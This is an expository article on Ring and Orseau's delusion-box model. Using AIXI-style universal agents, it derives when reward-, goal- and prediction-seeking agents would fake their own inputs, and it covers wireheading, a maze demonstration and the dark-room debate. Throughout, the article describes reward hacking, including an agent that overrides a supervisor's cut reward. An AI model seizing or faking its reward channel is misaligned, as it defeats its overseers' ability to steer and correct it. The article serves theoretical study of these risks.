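# Delusion boxes and the seizure of reward by universal reinforcement-learning agents

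## What is a universal agent, and how does reward reach it?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that can learn about, and plan within, any environment a computer program could simulate. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is a reinforcement-learning agent, which means it learns from a numerical score, the reward, that it receives as it acts. Nobody can build AIXI, but a few lines of mathematics define its behaviour, so researchers use it to study what an extremely capable reward-maximiser would do. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau argued that such an agent would fake its own reward if it had a "delusion box", a device that rewrites the agent's inputs. They argued that agents that pursue a fixed goal or try to predict their inputs would use the box too, but they did not argue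 this about an agent that seeks knowledge.

### Actions, percepts and programs

The model has two parts, an agent and an environment, which take turns. At each step the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which combines a reward with other input, such as a camera image. The agent has no other access to the world. The history, $h$, is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the agent and environment as machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

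In this theory, the environment is a program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. The program can be of any length, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that the class covers every physically realisable environment, including people and other living things, provided that a computer could in principle simulate physics. The theory does not require situations to repeat. The percept at step 1,000 may depend on something the agent did at step 3, so the agent has to keep the whole history.

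A program is consistent with a history if, given the actions in that history, it outputs exactly the percepts in it.

### The universal prior

The agent does not know which program it faces, so it starts with a degree of belief in each. AIXI gives a program of length $|q|$ bits the weight $2^{-|q|}$, which is the chance of writing that exact program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, which is a precise form of Occam's razor. Hutter took the idea from Ray Solomonoff, who had used it for pure prediction.

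To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only two candidate programs. The agent can go left or right, and each percept consists only of a reward.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Share of belief | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Reward for going left | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reward for going right | 0 | 1 |

The weights sum to 5/32, and dividing each by that sum gives the shares. If the agent goes left and receives 0.3, as both programs predicted, both survive and the odds stay at four to one. If it goes right and receives 1, the percept refutes program A. Only B's weight of 1/32 remains, so the agent's belief in B rises from 1/5 to 1. The agent learns here only by eliminating programs, so any two that survive keep their original odds, however long the history grows.

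With the full prior, the agent never becomes certain, because infinitely many longer programs have matched B so far but will later differ from it. Its predictions still become good. Solomonoff proved that the total expected squared error of his predictor, over all time, is bounded in proportion to the length of the shortest program for the true source. Hutter extends the convergence result to agents that act, but warns that good predictions are not enough to show that AIXI will eventually behave like an agent that knew the environment from the start.

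*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, defines a universal prior as one that gives every hypothesis in the class a weight above zero, because no evidence can raise the weight of a hypothesis that starts at zero. AIXI therefore gives some weight, from its first step, to environments in which a certain sequence of actions sets the reward directly.

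### How the agent chooses an action

Ring and Orseau write their general agent as $A^\rho$. Three things distinguish one such agent from another. The prior $\rho$ holds its beliefs about environments. The utility function $u$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any history. The horizon function $w(t,k)$ is the weight that the agent, deciding at step $t$, puts on utility at a later step $k$. Writing $o$ for a whole percept, $|h|$ for the number of steps in $h$, and $t = |h|+1$ for the step about to happen, the agent picks its action by three equations:

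$$a := \arg\max_{a}\; v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) := \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\; v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) := w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\; v_t(ha)$$

In the first equation, the agent takes the action with the highest value. The second defines the value of an action as an average over the percepts that might follow it, each weighted by its probability under the programs that are still consistent with the history. The third gives the value of the resulting longer history, which is its utility times the horizon weight, plus the value of the best next action. That action's value comes from the second equation, so the calculation repeats one step further into the future each time until the horizon weights fall to zero. The agent therefore alternates between maximising over its actions and averaging over the percepts that may follow.

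We can use the two programs above to calculate a decision. If utility is the latest reward and the agent counts only the next step, going left is worth 0.3 and going right is worth 4/5 × 0 + 1/5 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent goes left.

If the agent counts reward over two steps, it goes right first. Going left yields 0.3 but doesn't reveal whether it is in A or B, so it goes left again and ends with 0.6. If it goes right, the reward is 0 with probability 4/5, in which case it knows it is in A and goes left, for a total of 0.3. With probability 1/5 the reward is 1, in which case it knows it is in B and goes right again, for a total of 2. The expected total from going right first is therefore 4/5 × 0.3 + 1/5 × 2 = 0.64, which is more than 0.6.

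The extra 0.04 comes entirely from what the agent expects to learn, without any added bonus for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI explores only where it expects the information to increase its reward, and stops once it is sure enough. The example also shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on its horizon. Hutter illustrates this with chess where the only reward comes at the end of each won game. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly.

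### AIXI

$A^\rho$ is a reward-seeking agent, whatever its prior $\rho$, when its utility $u(h)$ is the reward in the latest percept. It is AIXI when $\rho$ is also the universal prior. Ring and Orseau give the agent a constant horizon, so that $w(t,k) = 1$ when $k - t \le m$ and 0 afterwards; the two-step decision above had $m = 1$. Other choices of $u$ give Ring and Orseau's other 2011 agents. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) remark that the formulation of $A^\rho$ only suggests a wide class of utility functions without developing it rigorously, and they supply a general theory in which optimal policies provably exist.

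AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment, and Aslanides lists results that count against AIXI, including that it explores too little to be guaranteed optimal even in the long run.

The universal agent is also incomputable, because the universal prior sums over every program that fits the history. Algorithms can only approximate that sum from below. Hutter constructed a version limited to programs of length $l$ that run for time $t$, but its computing time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, so it is impractical for programs of any interesting length.

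Ring and Orseau study incomputable agents such as AIXI because only an incomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that guarantee helps in thinking about the limits of computable agents. When a real system does something silly with its reward, the cause may be bad training or too little computation. Neither can explain the same behavior in AIXI, so the fault must lie in the objective or the prior. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide a recipe for building a modern combustion engine.

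AIXI is not computable, so no environment that it considers possible contains AIXI, and it cannot represent itself as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues count this among the theory's known shortcomings and cite recent work that extends the theory to embedded agents. The original model covers arguments about AIXI's inputs but must be extended to cover arguments about damage to AIXI's own code.

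### Reward as part of the input

In Ring and Orseau's notation, the reward-seeking agent splits each percept into two parts, $o_t = \langle \tilde{o}_t, r_t \rangle$, where $r_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 and $\tilde{o}_t$ is everything else. The utility of a history is the $r_t$ in its last percept. Every result about self-delusion in such agents depends on this definition, because it makes the agent's objective a function only of the agent's input.

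The designers of such an agent usually have a different picture in mind. For example, a person watches a robot clean a floor and presses a button when the floor is clean, and the robot learns to clean floors. Hutter has something similar in mind when he explains that the reward flows in only one direction because humans will eventually be the agent's environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Genewein and colleagues similarly describe the reward as a signal that carries partial information about the task.

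The equations have no separate terms for the supervisor, the button, the floor or the wire from the button to the robot, which are all part of the program $q$. Suppose that in one future the floor is clean and the supervisor presses the button, and in another the robot has taped the button down. The robot can tell these futures apart because its camera images differ. But its utility function depends only on the reward $r_t$, which is the same in both, so it assigns them the same value. AIXI forms beliefs about which actions lead to which rewards, but it forms beliefs about what the rewards were for only insofar as they help it predict rewards.

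The barrier between the two machines in Hutter's picture does not keep the reward out of the agent's reach. The agent cannot write directly on the environment's work tape, but its actions are inputs to the environment's program $q$, which also outputs the reward. Whether some sequence of actions can fix the reward at 1 depends on $q$, and a program in which a robot can reach the button is as legitimate as one in which it can't.

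The bounds on the reward matter too. Hutter assumes that rewards are nonnegative and have a maximum, partly so that expected values exist. With a maximum of 1, the best future that an agent can have is an unbroken run of ones, and honest work under a demanding supervisor will often bring less. (The position of the range also makes a difference: Wyeth and Hutter mention the suicidal behaviour of agents whose rewards are negative.)

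### Wireheading

Wireheading is the usual name for gaining reward by acting on the reward signal or its source instead of doing the intended task. The word comes from science fiction. Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* is about the death of a "wirehead", a person addicted to an electric current delivered by wire to the brain's pleasure centre. Niven could draw on real experiments, which *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) first reported in rats.

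The discovery that rats will seek out electrical stimulation of the brain was an accident. Thompson (1999) recounts in *James Olds*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, that Olds went into the laboratory at McGill University one Sunday morning to check a newly implanted electrode, which had missed its target in the midbrain. He gave the rat quarter-second bursts of current with a hand-held button and noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last one. Later he starved a rat for a day and put it on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm, and it always stopped there without going on to the food. A rat that could stimulate its own brain by pressing a lever did so about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A University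 of Michigan review from the 1960s, *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, gives rates of up to 10,000 presses an hour for electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus. Animals with electrodes there went on for hours and stopped only when exhausted.

The two halves of the experiment match the two pictures of reward fairly well. While Olds held the button, he could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by rewarding each step in the right direction. Once the rat had the lever, its reward no longer depended on his opinion of its behaviour. The match is imperfect because the experimenters built the lever and the rat learned its use by pressing it, whereas AIXI could in principle infer that such a lever exists and plan a route to it before touching it.

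This kind of planning is easy to reproduce on a small scale. Aslanides put a simplified, computable relative of AIXI in a grid maze with a reward dispenser hidden on one tile. Another tile let the agent modify itself so that every later percept carried the maximum reward. The agent, which could plan six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser until the self-modification tile was within six steps, then went straight to that tile.

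## Why does a reward-seeking agent use the delusion box?

The maze demonstration illustrated a claim that people had made about AIXI for more than a decade. According to a wiki entry on LessWrong (2013), a discussion site about rationality and AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. The entry cites a January 2005 message on SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology. Hutter raised the same possibility in his 2005 book, but thought AIXI would probably not take control of the channel.

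Ring and Orseau turned the claim into a model, which they published in the proceedings of the 2011 conference on Artificial General Intelligence in Mountain View, California. A companion paper covered agents that can modify their own code. The two papers won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize.

### How the box works

Ring and Orseau begin with a robot that is meant to explore. If its designers reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, it soon learns to do both by turning in circles. An agent in the real world can probably find better shortcuts, because it has a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including whatever carries information to its sensors. The delusion box is an abstract model of any mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs directly, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

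The model splits the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world in which the designers want the agent to work. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent, and every percept passes through it. The agent's action also has two parts:

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t \rangle$$

Here $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action, such as turning a wheel, and goes to the inner environment. The other part, $d_t$, is a program, and goes to the box. When the inner environment outputs a percept $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

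$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The program can turn any percept into any other, but it cannot produce one outside the normal range, so the agent's reward is still at most 1. At the start, the box runs the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so an agent that never changes the program receives exactly what the inner environment outputs.

Suppose a cleaning robot leaves the floor dirty and its supervisor gives it a reward of 0.2. The table shows what the robot would receive under three programs.

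| Program in the box | Image received | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Dirty floor | 0.2 |
| Replace the reward with 1 | Dirty floor | 1 |
| Replace the whole percept | Clean floor | 1 |

The box and the inner environment together make up one program. To the agent, this program is an environment like any other, and the three equations that define the agent's behaviour apply unchanged. The agent has to learn from experience that its actions have two parts, as it learns everything else.

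Ring and Orseau assume for simplicity that the inner environment cannot read the program in the box. A supervisor in the inner environment can notice that the robot has stopped cleaning, but if she responds by cutting its reward to 0, the box replaces the 0 with a 1. Using the box also doesn't prevent the agent from doing anything else in this model, because it sends its program and its ordinary action in the same step. The robot could fake its reward and go on cleaning the floor, but it has no reason to clean, since its reward is 1 either way.

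Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to experiments in which a rat's action sends current to the reward centre of its brain. With the box, the agent's action raises the reward it observes. Hibbard adds that the analogy can't be this exact for agents that have no reward signal.

### Deriving the threshold

Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 1 that the reward-seeking agent will use the delusion box to maximise its utility, and they say that it does so "trivially". If the agent is certain that the box exists, it knows that it can use the box to receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Without the box it receives some average reward $\bar r$, so it does better with the box whenever $\bar r$ is less than 1.

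The derivation is only needed for an agent that is unsure whether there is a box. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability that the agent gives to its existence. Let $v(\text{yes})$ be the expected reward per step if the agent uses the box and $v(\text{no})$ the expected reward per step if it works honestly. (Multiplying both by the number of steps gives the totals, and does not change which is larger.)

Start with using the box. If it exists, the agent gets 1. If it doesn't exist, the agent has sent a program to nothing, and it is hard to say what happens then, but the reward cannot fall below 0. So

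$$v(\text{yes}) \;\ge\; P(DB)\cdot 1 + (1-P(DB))\cdot 0 \;=\; P(DB)$$

Now take honest work. If the box exists, honest work earns $\bar r$ on average. If it doesn't, honest work may earn more or less than that, but it cannot earn more than 1. So

$$v(\text{no}) \;\le\; P(DB)\cdot \bar r + (1-P(DB))\cdot 1 \;=\; 1 - P(DB)\,(1-\bar r)$$

The agent is bound to prefer the box once the least that it can expect from using it exceeds the most that it can expect from honest work:

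$$P(DB) \;>\; 1 - P(DB)\,(1-\bar r)$$

Moving the terms with $P(DB)$ to the left gives $P(DB)\,(2-\bar r) > 1$, and therefore

$$P(DB) \;>\; \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent uses the box once the probability it assigns to the box existing passes a threshold, which rises with the reward from honest work. The threshold is 0.5 if honest work earns nothing, about 0.67 if it earns 0.5 per step, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. It reaches 1 only when honest work already earns the maximum, because the box then adds nothing.

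This comparison leaves out a third plan that the agent's equations allow, which is to work honestly now and use the box later. An agent might therefore conceivably keep putting the box off. But if a failed attempt does the same harm whenever the agent makes it, using the box now differs from using it from the next step onwards only in the current step. The two bounds for that step are the same as before, so the threshold is also the same, and past it the agent loses by waiting.

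### How soon would the agent try it?

The threshold is the latest point at which the agent turns to the box. The derivation assumes the worst about everything it leaves unknown. In a world without a box, it allows for the possibility that the agent loses all future reward by sending a program, and that honest work would have earned the maximum at every step. Few environments are that harsh, so most agents would turn to the box much sooner.

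Suppose instead that the agent counts the next 100 steps, and that honest work earns 0.5 per step whether or not there is a box. If the agent tries the box and there isn't one, it earns nothing for that step, learns that the box does not exist and goes back to work. Its total reward over the 100 steps is then:

| | The box exists | There is no box |
|---|---|---|
| Never try it | 50 | 50 |
| Try it at once | 100 | 49.5 |

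By trying the box, the agent could gain 50 or lose 0.5. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss when $50 \cdot P(DB) > 0.5 \cdot (1-P(DB))$, or when $P(DB)$ is above 1/101, just under 1%. The general bound for the same honest reward was 67%.

The attempt is an experiment, like going right in the example with programs A and B. The agent makes it because the answer could be worth a lot, even though the answer will probably be no. For a horizon of $n$ steps, the attempt pays when

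$$P(DB) \;>\; \frac{\bar r}{\bar r + n\,(1-\bar r)}$$

The next table compares this with the general threshold.

| Honest reward per step | General threshold | Cheap trial, 100 steps | Cheap trial, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | any chance at all | any chance at all |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 50% | 1.0% |

A supervisor can discourage the agent from using the delusion box by giving it high reward, but this works less well as the agent's horizon grows. An agent that earns 0.99 per step and looks 100 steps ahead will leave the box alone unless it thinks the box has at least about an even chance of working. With a longer horizon, the small gain from each step of faked reward adds up to more, while the reward lost in a failed attempt stays the same. The supervisor also has to keep the average at 0.99 without giving nearly full reward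 for bad work, which would make the reward useless for teaching.

These figures are low because a failed attempt loses the agent little reward. If failure wrecked the robot and left it with no reward for all 100 steps, an agent that earns 0.5 per step would try the box only if it thought the box was more likely than not to work.

### Would a different prior help?

The derivation does not use the universal prior, and the agent can arrive at the probability $P(DB)$ in any way. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments hold for any prior, however the agent computes its predictions. Hibbard also considers an agent that relies on the single most probable program instead of averaging over many, which is closer to how people build real systems, and finds that the arguments about self-delusion still hold.

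The prior affects when the agent first tries the box. Suppose that only two programs fit the agent's history, and that the one with a box is $k$ bits longer than the one without. AIXI then puts the odds on the box at 1 to $2^k$. If the honest reward is 0.5 and trials lose little reward, it tries the box when its horizon is longer than $2^k$ steps. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead will therefore try a box that takes 6 extra bits to describe, but not one that takes 7. A designer could use the prior to rule out the attempt only by giving zero weight to every environment with a box, and the agent could then never learn about a box that existed.

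Like the prior, the shape of the horizon does not affect the argument. Ring and Orseau use a constant horizon but note that their discussion also holds for other computable horizons. The bounds apply to the reward at each step, so they hold however the agent weights those steps.

Requiring the agent to prove that its plans are good would not help either. Ring and Orseau remark that the agent would still use the box if it were a Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version will achieve more utility. This makes sense because a proof requirement blocks only changes that fail to increase the agent's utility, and using the box does increase it.

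The argument works only if the agent's utility depends solely on its inputs, which is also the feature the LessWrong entry identifies.

### Why Ring and Orseau did not call it a theorem

Ring and Orseau say they chose to present "statements" and "arguments" rather than the more rigorous "theorems" and "proofs". Hibbard agrees that the arguments, although they look formal, are not complete proofs. The algebra above is sound, but there are gaps in the premises it relies on.

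The largest gap in the argument is that it assumes the agent's belief in the box, $P(DB)$, is high enough for the argument to work. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has reached this belief after exploring its environment, but they do not derive it from the agent's own behaviour. Whether AIXI would ever explore enough to form that belief is a separate question.

The meaning of $P(DB)$ is also a little imprecise. An environment is only a program, and nothing in it is labelled as a box. If some sequence of actions leads to an unbroken run of ones, the environment could be described either as containing a box that overwrites the reward or as a world that gives those rewards without a box. The percepts are the same under both descriptions, so the agent behaves the same way, but a theorem would have to define exactly which programs count towards $P(DB)$.

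Similarly, $\bar r$ appears as a single number, but the reward for honest work depends on the agent's policy and the history so far. A proof would have to account for this, for instance by using the reward of the best policy that never reprograms the box. These last two gaps look easy to repair, and neither gives much reason to doubt the conclusion.

The first gap disappears for an agent that knows its environment completely, because $P(DB)$ is 1 from the start. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to end up behaving like this informed agent, but they have not proved it, and Hutter's warning that good predictions do not guarantee good behaviour applies here.

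### The maze again

The self-modification tile in Aslanides's maze is a simple delusion box. It delivers a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely. Unlike with Ring and Orseau's box, the agent has to walk to the tile and needs to visit it only once. The rest of the maze follows the pattern of the thesis's other experiments, which used a 10-by-10 grid with a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four.

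The agent, called AI$\xi$, weighs possible environments as AIXI does, but only from a small set that the programmer supplies. It plans by sampling possible futures, because examining all of them would take too long. It went straight to the tile without ever having stepped on it, so its model must already have included what the tile does. The programmer had therefore supplied the belief in the box that Ring and Orseau's argument assumes.

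After stepping on the tile, the agent stopped pursuing the dispenser or anything else, as the equations predict. Once every action brings the same enormous reward, the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

The demonstration is a weak test of the threshold. In the theory, faked reward is at most 1, so an agent that gets 0.5 without the box can at most double its reward, and its choice depends on how strongly it believes the box will work. A reward of $10^{16}$ would attract the agent even if it thought the tile very unlikely to work. Aslanides built the maze to illustrate wireheading, which the thesis calls rational "almost by definition" for an agent that maximises reward. The thesis reports no statistics over repeated runs. The maze does confirm that the behaviour needs neither infinite computing power nor the universal prior, since a planner that runs in a web browser and looks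 six steps ahead is enough, provided that it knows about the tile.

### Faking the reward while seeing the world

The reward-seeking agent needs to deceive itself only about its reward. For example, the second program in the robot's table replaces the reward but leaves the image of the dirty floor unchanged. Ring and Orseau say the agent's behaviour is comparable to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information about the world.

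The agent can even keep track of the reward it would have received without the box. Ring and Orseau later consider a box that copies the inner environment's whole output, including the original reward, into the part of the percept that carries other information. The cleaning robot would then receive a reward of 1 and an accurate record that its supervisor gave it 0.2.

The argument shows only that the agent can keep a clear view of the world, not that it will. If nothing can ever interfere with the box, the third program, which also replaces the image, is worth exactly as much to the agent as the second. Ring and Orseau's agent breaks such ties by a fixed ordering of its actions, so whether it keeps seeing the dirty floor could depend on which program comes first in that ordering. A clear view is useful to the agent only if events in the inner environment could cut off its reward.

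### Doesn't the agent know that the reward is fake?

An agent this intelligent would know that its reward was fake, but it would use the box anyway. The robot may be certain that its own program produced the 1, that the floor is dirty and that its supervisor is unhappy. But, as with the taped-down button, its utility does not depend on where the reward came from. Ring and Orseau write that, from the agent's perspective, "it is just doing its job". The agent's beliefs affect its choice only by setting the probabilities of future percepts, and it is nearly certain that using the box will lead to a reward of 1. Understanding the box better makes the agent more confident in using it.

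A reward-seeking agent has no reason to care that the reward from a delusion box is fake. A forger has to care about fake notes because a shopkeeper may refuse them, but the agent never spends its reward. Nobody checks the reward at a later step, and it is not a means to anything else the agent values. It is fake only in relation to what the designers meant it to indicate. The agent may well work out what they meant, but its utility function doesn't depend on that.

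People sometimes turn down a pleasure because they know it rests on a falsehood. They can do so because they also care about other things, such as whether their friends really like them. A reward-seeking agent, by definition, values only reward.

A designer could in principle write a utility function that assigns 0 to any history in which the agent has reprogrammed the box, because the history includes the agent's actions as well as its percepts. But the designer would have to recognise in advance every action that amounts to reprogramming the box, in an environment that the agent itself has yet to learn about. The resulting agent would also no longer be reward-seeking, so Statement 1 would not apply to it.

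## Do goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents deceive themselves too?

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent can use the delusion box even if it receives no reward. They considered two such agents, one that pursues a fixed goal and one that tries to predict its inputs, and concluded that both would use the box. The percepts of these agents are plain observations, whereas AIXI's input also includes a number for reward, which it can fake. If they are right, a designer who accepts Statement 1 could not solve the problem just by removing that number.

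### A goal defined by observations

The goal-seeking agent has a test, $g$, which takes all the observations so far and returns 1 at the step when they satisfy the goal. At every other step it returns 0:

$$u(h) = g(o_1, \dots, o_{|h|})$$

The agent can reach the goal only once, so its total utility is at most 1. To favor reaching the goal sooner, Ring and Orseau use the horizon $w(t,k) = 2^{t-k}$, which halves the value of success with each step of delay. Success after $n$ steps is then worth $2^{-n}$, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the comparison below.

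Suppose the cleaning robot reaches its goal when three images in a row show a clean floor. Actually cleaning the floor takes seven steps and looking at it takes three, so the robot succeeds at step 10, which is worth 1/1024. With the box, the robot can send itself three pictures of a clean floor and succeed at step 3, which is worth 1/8, or 128 times as much.

Statement 2 turns this into a threshold. Let $f$ be the length of the shortest run of observations that would pass the test, and $l$ the number of steps that honest success takes. Faking is worth $2^{-f}$ if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, while honest work is worth at most $2^{-l}$ either way:

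$$v(\text{yes}) \;\ge\; P(DB)\cdot 2^{-f} \qquad\qquad v(\text{no}) \;\le\; 2^{-l}$$

The agent is therefore bound to use the box once

$$P(DB) \;>\; 2^{\,f-l}$$

For the robot this threshold is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%, whereas for a reward-seeking agent it was never below 50%. Each further step that faking saves halves the threshold, so if honest work takes 20 steps longer than faking, the threshold is about one in a million. This agent is therefore most likely to fake ambitious goals. Under the universal prior, each step saved offsets about one extra bit in the description of a world with a box.

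The threshold is so low partly because Ring and Orseau assume that honest success takes $l$ steps whether or not there is a box. For the reward-seeking agent, they allowed that a world without a box might give the maximum reward. If we are equally cautious here and allow that honest work in a world without a box might succeed as fast as the fake, the threshold becomes $1/(2 - 2^{f-l})$, which is just over 50% for the robot. The right figure depends on how well the robot knows its job. If it has cleaned this floor before and knows that it needs ten steps, 0.8% is right.

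A brief trial of the box lowers the threshold much less than it did for the reward-seeking agent. If the robot tries the box, sees a dirty floor and goes back to work, it succeeds at step 11 instead of step 10, which halves the value of its success. The trial is worthwhile when $P(DB)$ is above 1/255, or about 0.4%.

### When the argument for Statement 2 fails

If the shortest fake is as long as the honest route, then $f = l$ and the threshold is 1, so by this argument the agent has no reason to use the box. A designer could try to arrange this with a longer test, such as one that requires images of all ten steps of the cleaning. But this works only if the robot is sure that it can clean the floor. If honest work succeeds with probability $p$, it is worth $p \cdot 2^{-l}$, and the threshold falls to $p \cdot 2^{f-l}$. A robot that gives itself a 60% chance of success will therefore fake all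 ten images once it is more than 60% sure that the box will work.

An agent with unlimited computing power could deceive itself even if its goal were to see a secret, such as a password that somebody has locked in a safe. The test for the goal has to recognise the right password, and the agent's equations already have it evaluate its utility for every possible future, so it will find an observation that passes. A real system might not manage this search, so a goal that is easy to check but hard to guess would give it some protection.

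The argument also fails if the goal depends on something other than observations. If the goal concerned the floor itself and not images of it, three fake pictures would not achieve it. But the designer would then have to specify how the agent works out the state of the floor.

### An agent that wants to predict

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, and 0 otherwise. It predicts the observation that is most probable given its prior and its history. Like the reward-seeking agent, it gives equal weight to each of the next $m$ steps. It can improve its score by learning more about the world, much as a scientist would, or by making its inputs easier to predict.

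To compare them, we need to know how many errors it costs to learn a world. Suppose that each observation is a single bit. The agent predicts whichever bit has more weight behind it among the programs that still fit the history. If it is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong too, and the agent discards them. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after $n$ errors at most $2^{-n}$ is left. The true program $q$ is never wrong, so its weight $\rho(q)$ is always part of what is left. Therefore

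$$\rho(q) \le 2^{-n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \le -\log_2 \rho(q)$$

Under the universal prior this bound is simply the length of the program, so a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe costs at most 1,000 errors. (With richer observations, the most probable one may have less than half of the weight behind it, and an error may then discard less. Ring and Orseau give the number of errors only as an approximation.)

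The true world is one of the programs that contain a delusion box, so the set of all such programs has more weight than the true world alone. If the set's weight is 1/1024, the agent needs about 10 errors to learn that it has some box, compared with up to 1,000 to learn exactly which world it is in. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will not go on to learn which world it is in. Once worlds with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, it programs the box to output something predictable, such as endless zeros (Statement 3). Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, restates the argument more simply as the box's output being more predictable than the world.

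The bound of 10 errors holds if the agent sends itself zeros from the beginning. Every world with a box then predicts zeros, whatever lies behind the box, so the agent discards none of them. If the agent instead watches the inner environment while it learns about the box, the bound may not hold, because the agent also discards many worlds that have a box but whose inner environment doesn't match what it sees.

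The delusion box is worth less to the prediction-seeking agent than to the reward-seeking one. The reward-seeking agent can collect faked reward at every step it plans for, but the prediction-seeking agent gains only by avoiding future errors, and in this example there are never more than 1,000 of those. Even without the box, it would eventually stop making errors, so an agent that already knows its world well would gain very little from using it. Under the universal prior, however, the agent is never certain of its world, and even a very small gain is enough to make it choose the box if doing so has no drawback.

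The result also depends on a definition that makes the predictor use the learner's beliefs for its predictions, even when it plans with full knowledge of its environment. The environment is a deterministic program, so if the predictor could also use that knowledge to predict, it would never make an error and would have no reason to use the box.

### Why these agents blind themselves

Ring and Orseau say that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, unlike the reward-seeking agent, have to replace what the environment sends them and so blind themselves to the real world, which makes them more like human drug users. How blind they become depends on what determines their utility.

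| Agent | Utility depends on | What the agent has to overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | The reward |
| Goal-seeking | Whatever the test examines | Those observations, until the test is passed |
| Prediction-seeking | Every observation | Anything it cannot already predict, at every step |

The goal-seeking robot is blind for only three steps. After that, it has received all the utility it can ever get, so it has no reason to look at the world or to avoid looking at it. If it had a second camera that the test ignored, it could leave that camera alone throughout.

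A prediction-seeking agent that succeeds completely learns nothing from its observations, because an agent can learn from an observation only if it was unsure what the observation would be. The reward-seeking agent avoids this because it needs to be certain only of its reward.

### The dark room

Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar problem in a theory of the brain, Karl Friston's free-energy principle. According to this principle, living things perceive and act to keep surprise low, where surprise is how improbable an organism's sensory input is under its model of the world. (Strictly, the organism minimises free energy, which is never less than the surprise.) Critics asked why animals do not then find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

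Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) set out the dispute as a conversation among themselves in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton presents a dilemma. If organisms respond to raw sensory data without interpreting it, the best way to reduce surprise is to block the data out or move to the nearest dark room. If they may interpret the data in any way, they can avoid the dark room, but then the theory fits almost any behaviour and seems true by definition.

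Friston replies that the critics have confused $H(s)$, the average unpredictability of the sensory signals by themselves, with $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprise of an organism with a particular model $m$. $H(s)$ is low in a dark room, but the theory concerns $H(s \mid m)$. An animal that has evolved to expect food, company and daylight will find a dark room very surprising and will leave, while animals that live in caves have evolved to expect caves.

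Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection. They pointed out that people dance, ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and doubted that every such motive comes down to reducing errors in the long run. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answered in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms are optimists. In Sun and Firestone's summary of this answer, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, organisms predict full bellies and steady blood sugar, and when the prediction fails they act to make it true.

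### Would the reply help the prediction-seeking agent?

The reply does not help the agent as Ring and Orseau define it, because the reply relies on expectations that an organism keeps even when the evidence goes against them. Van de Cruys and colleagues write that some predictions about the body have innate high precision, meaning that the organism gives them great weight. Ring and Orseau's agent has no such fixed expectations. It expects whatever its history and its own actions make probable, so if it has set the box to output zeros, it expects zeros.

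We could give the agent fixed expectations. Active inference, the account of action that Friston and others built on the free-energy principle, allows for this. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes these expectations as a desired probability distribution over future sensor values, which the agent tries to match. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) notes that designers generally have to specify these preferences in advance, and that some designers treat the reward signal as the observation the agent desires.

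An agent that expected a football match would leave the dark room, but it could still deceive itself. The delusion box can output any observation, so the agent could use it to watch a match that nobody is playing. Thornton imagines a similar problem with a camera robot that is meant to film football but expects to see fine texture everywhere. It wanders about the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.

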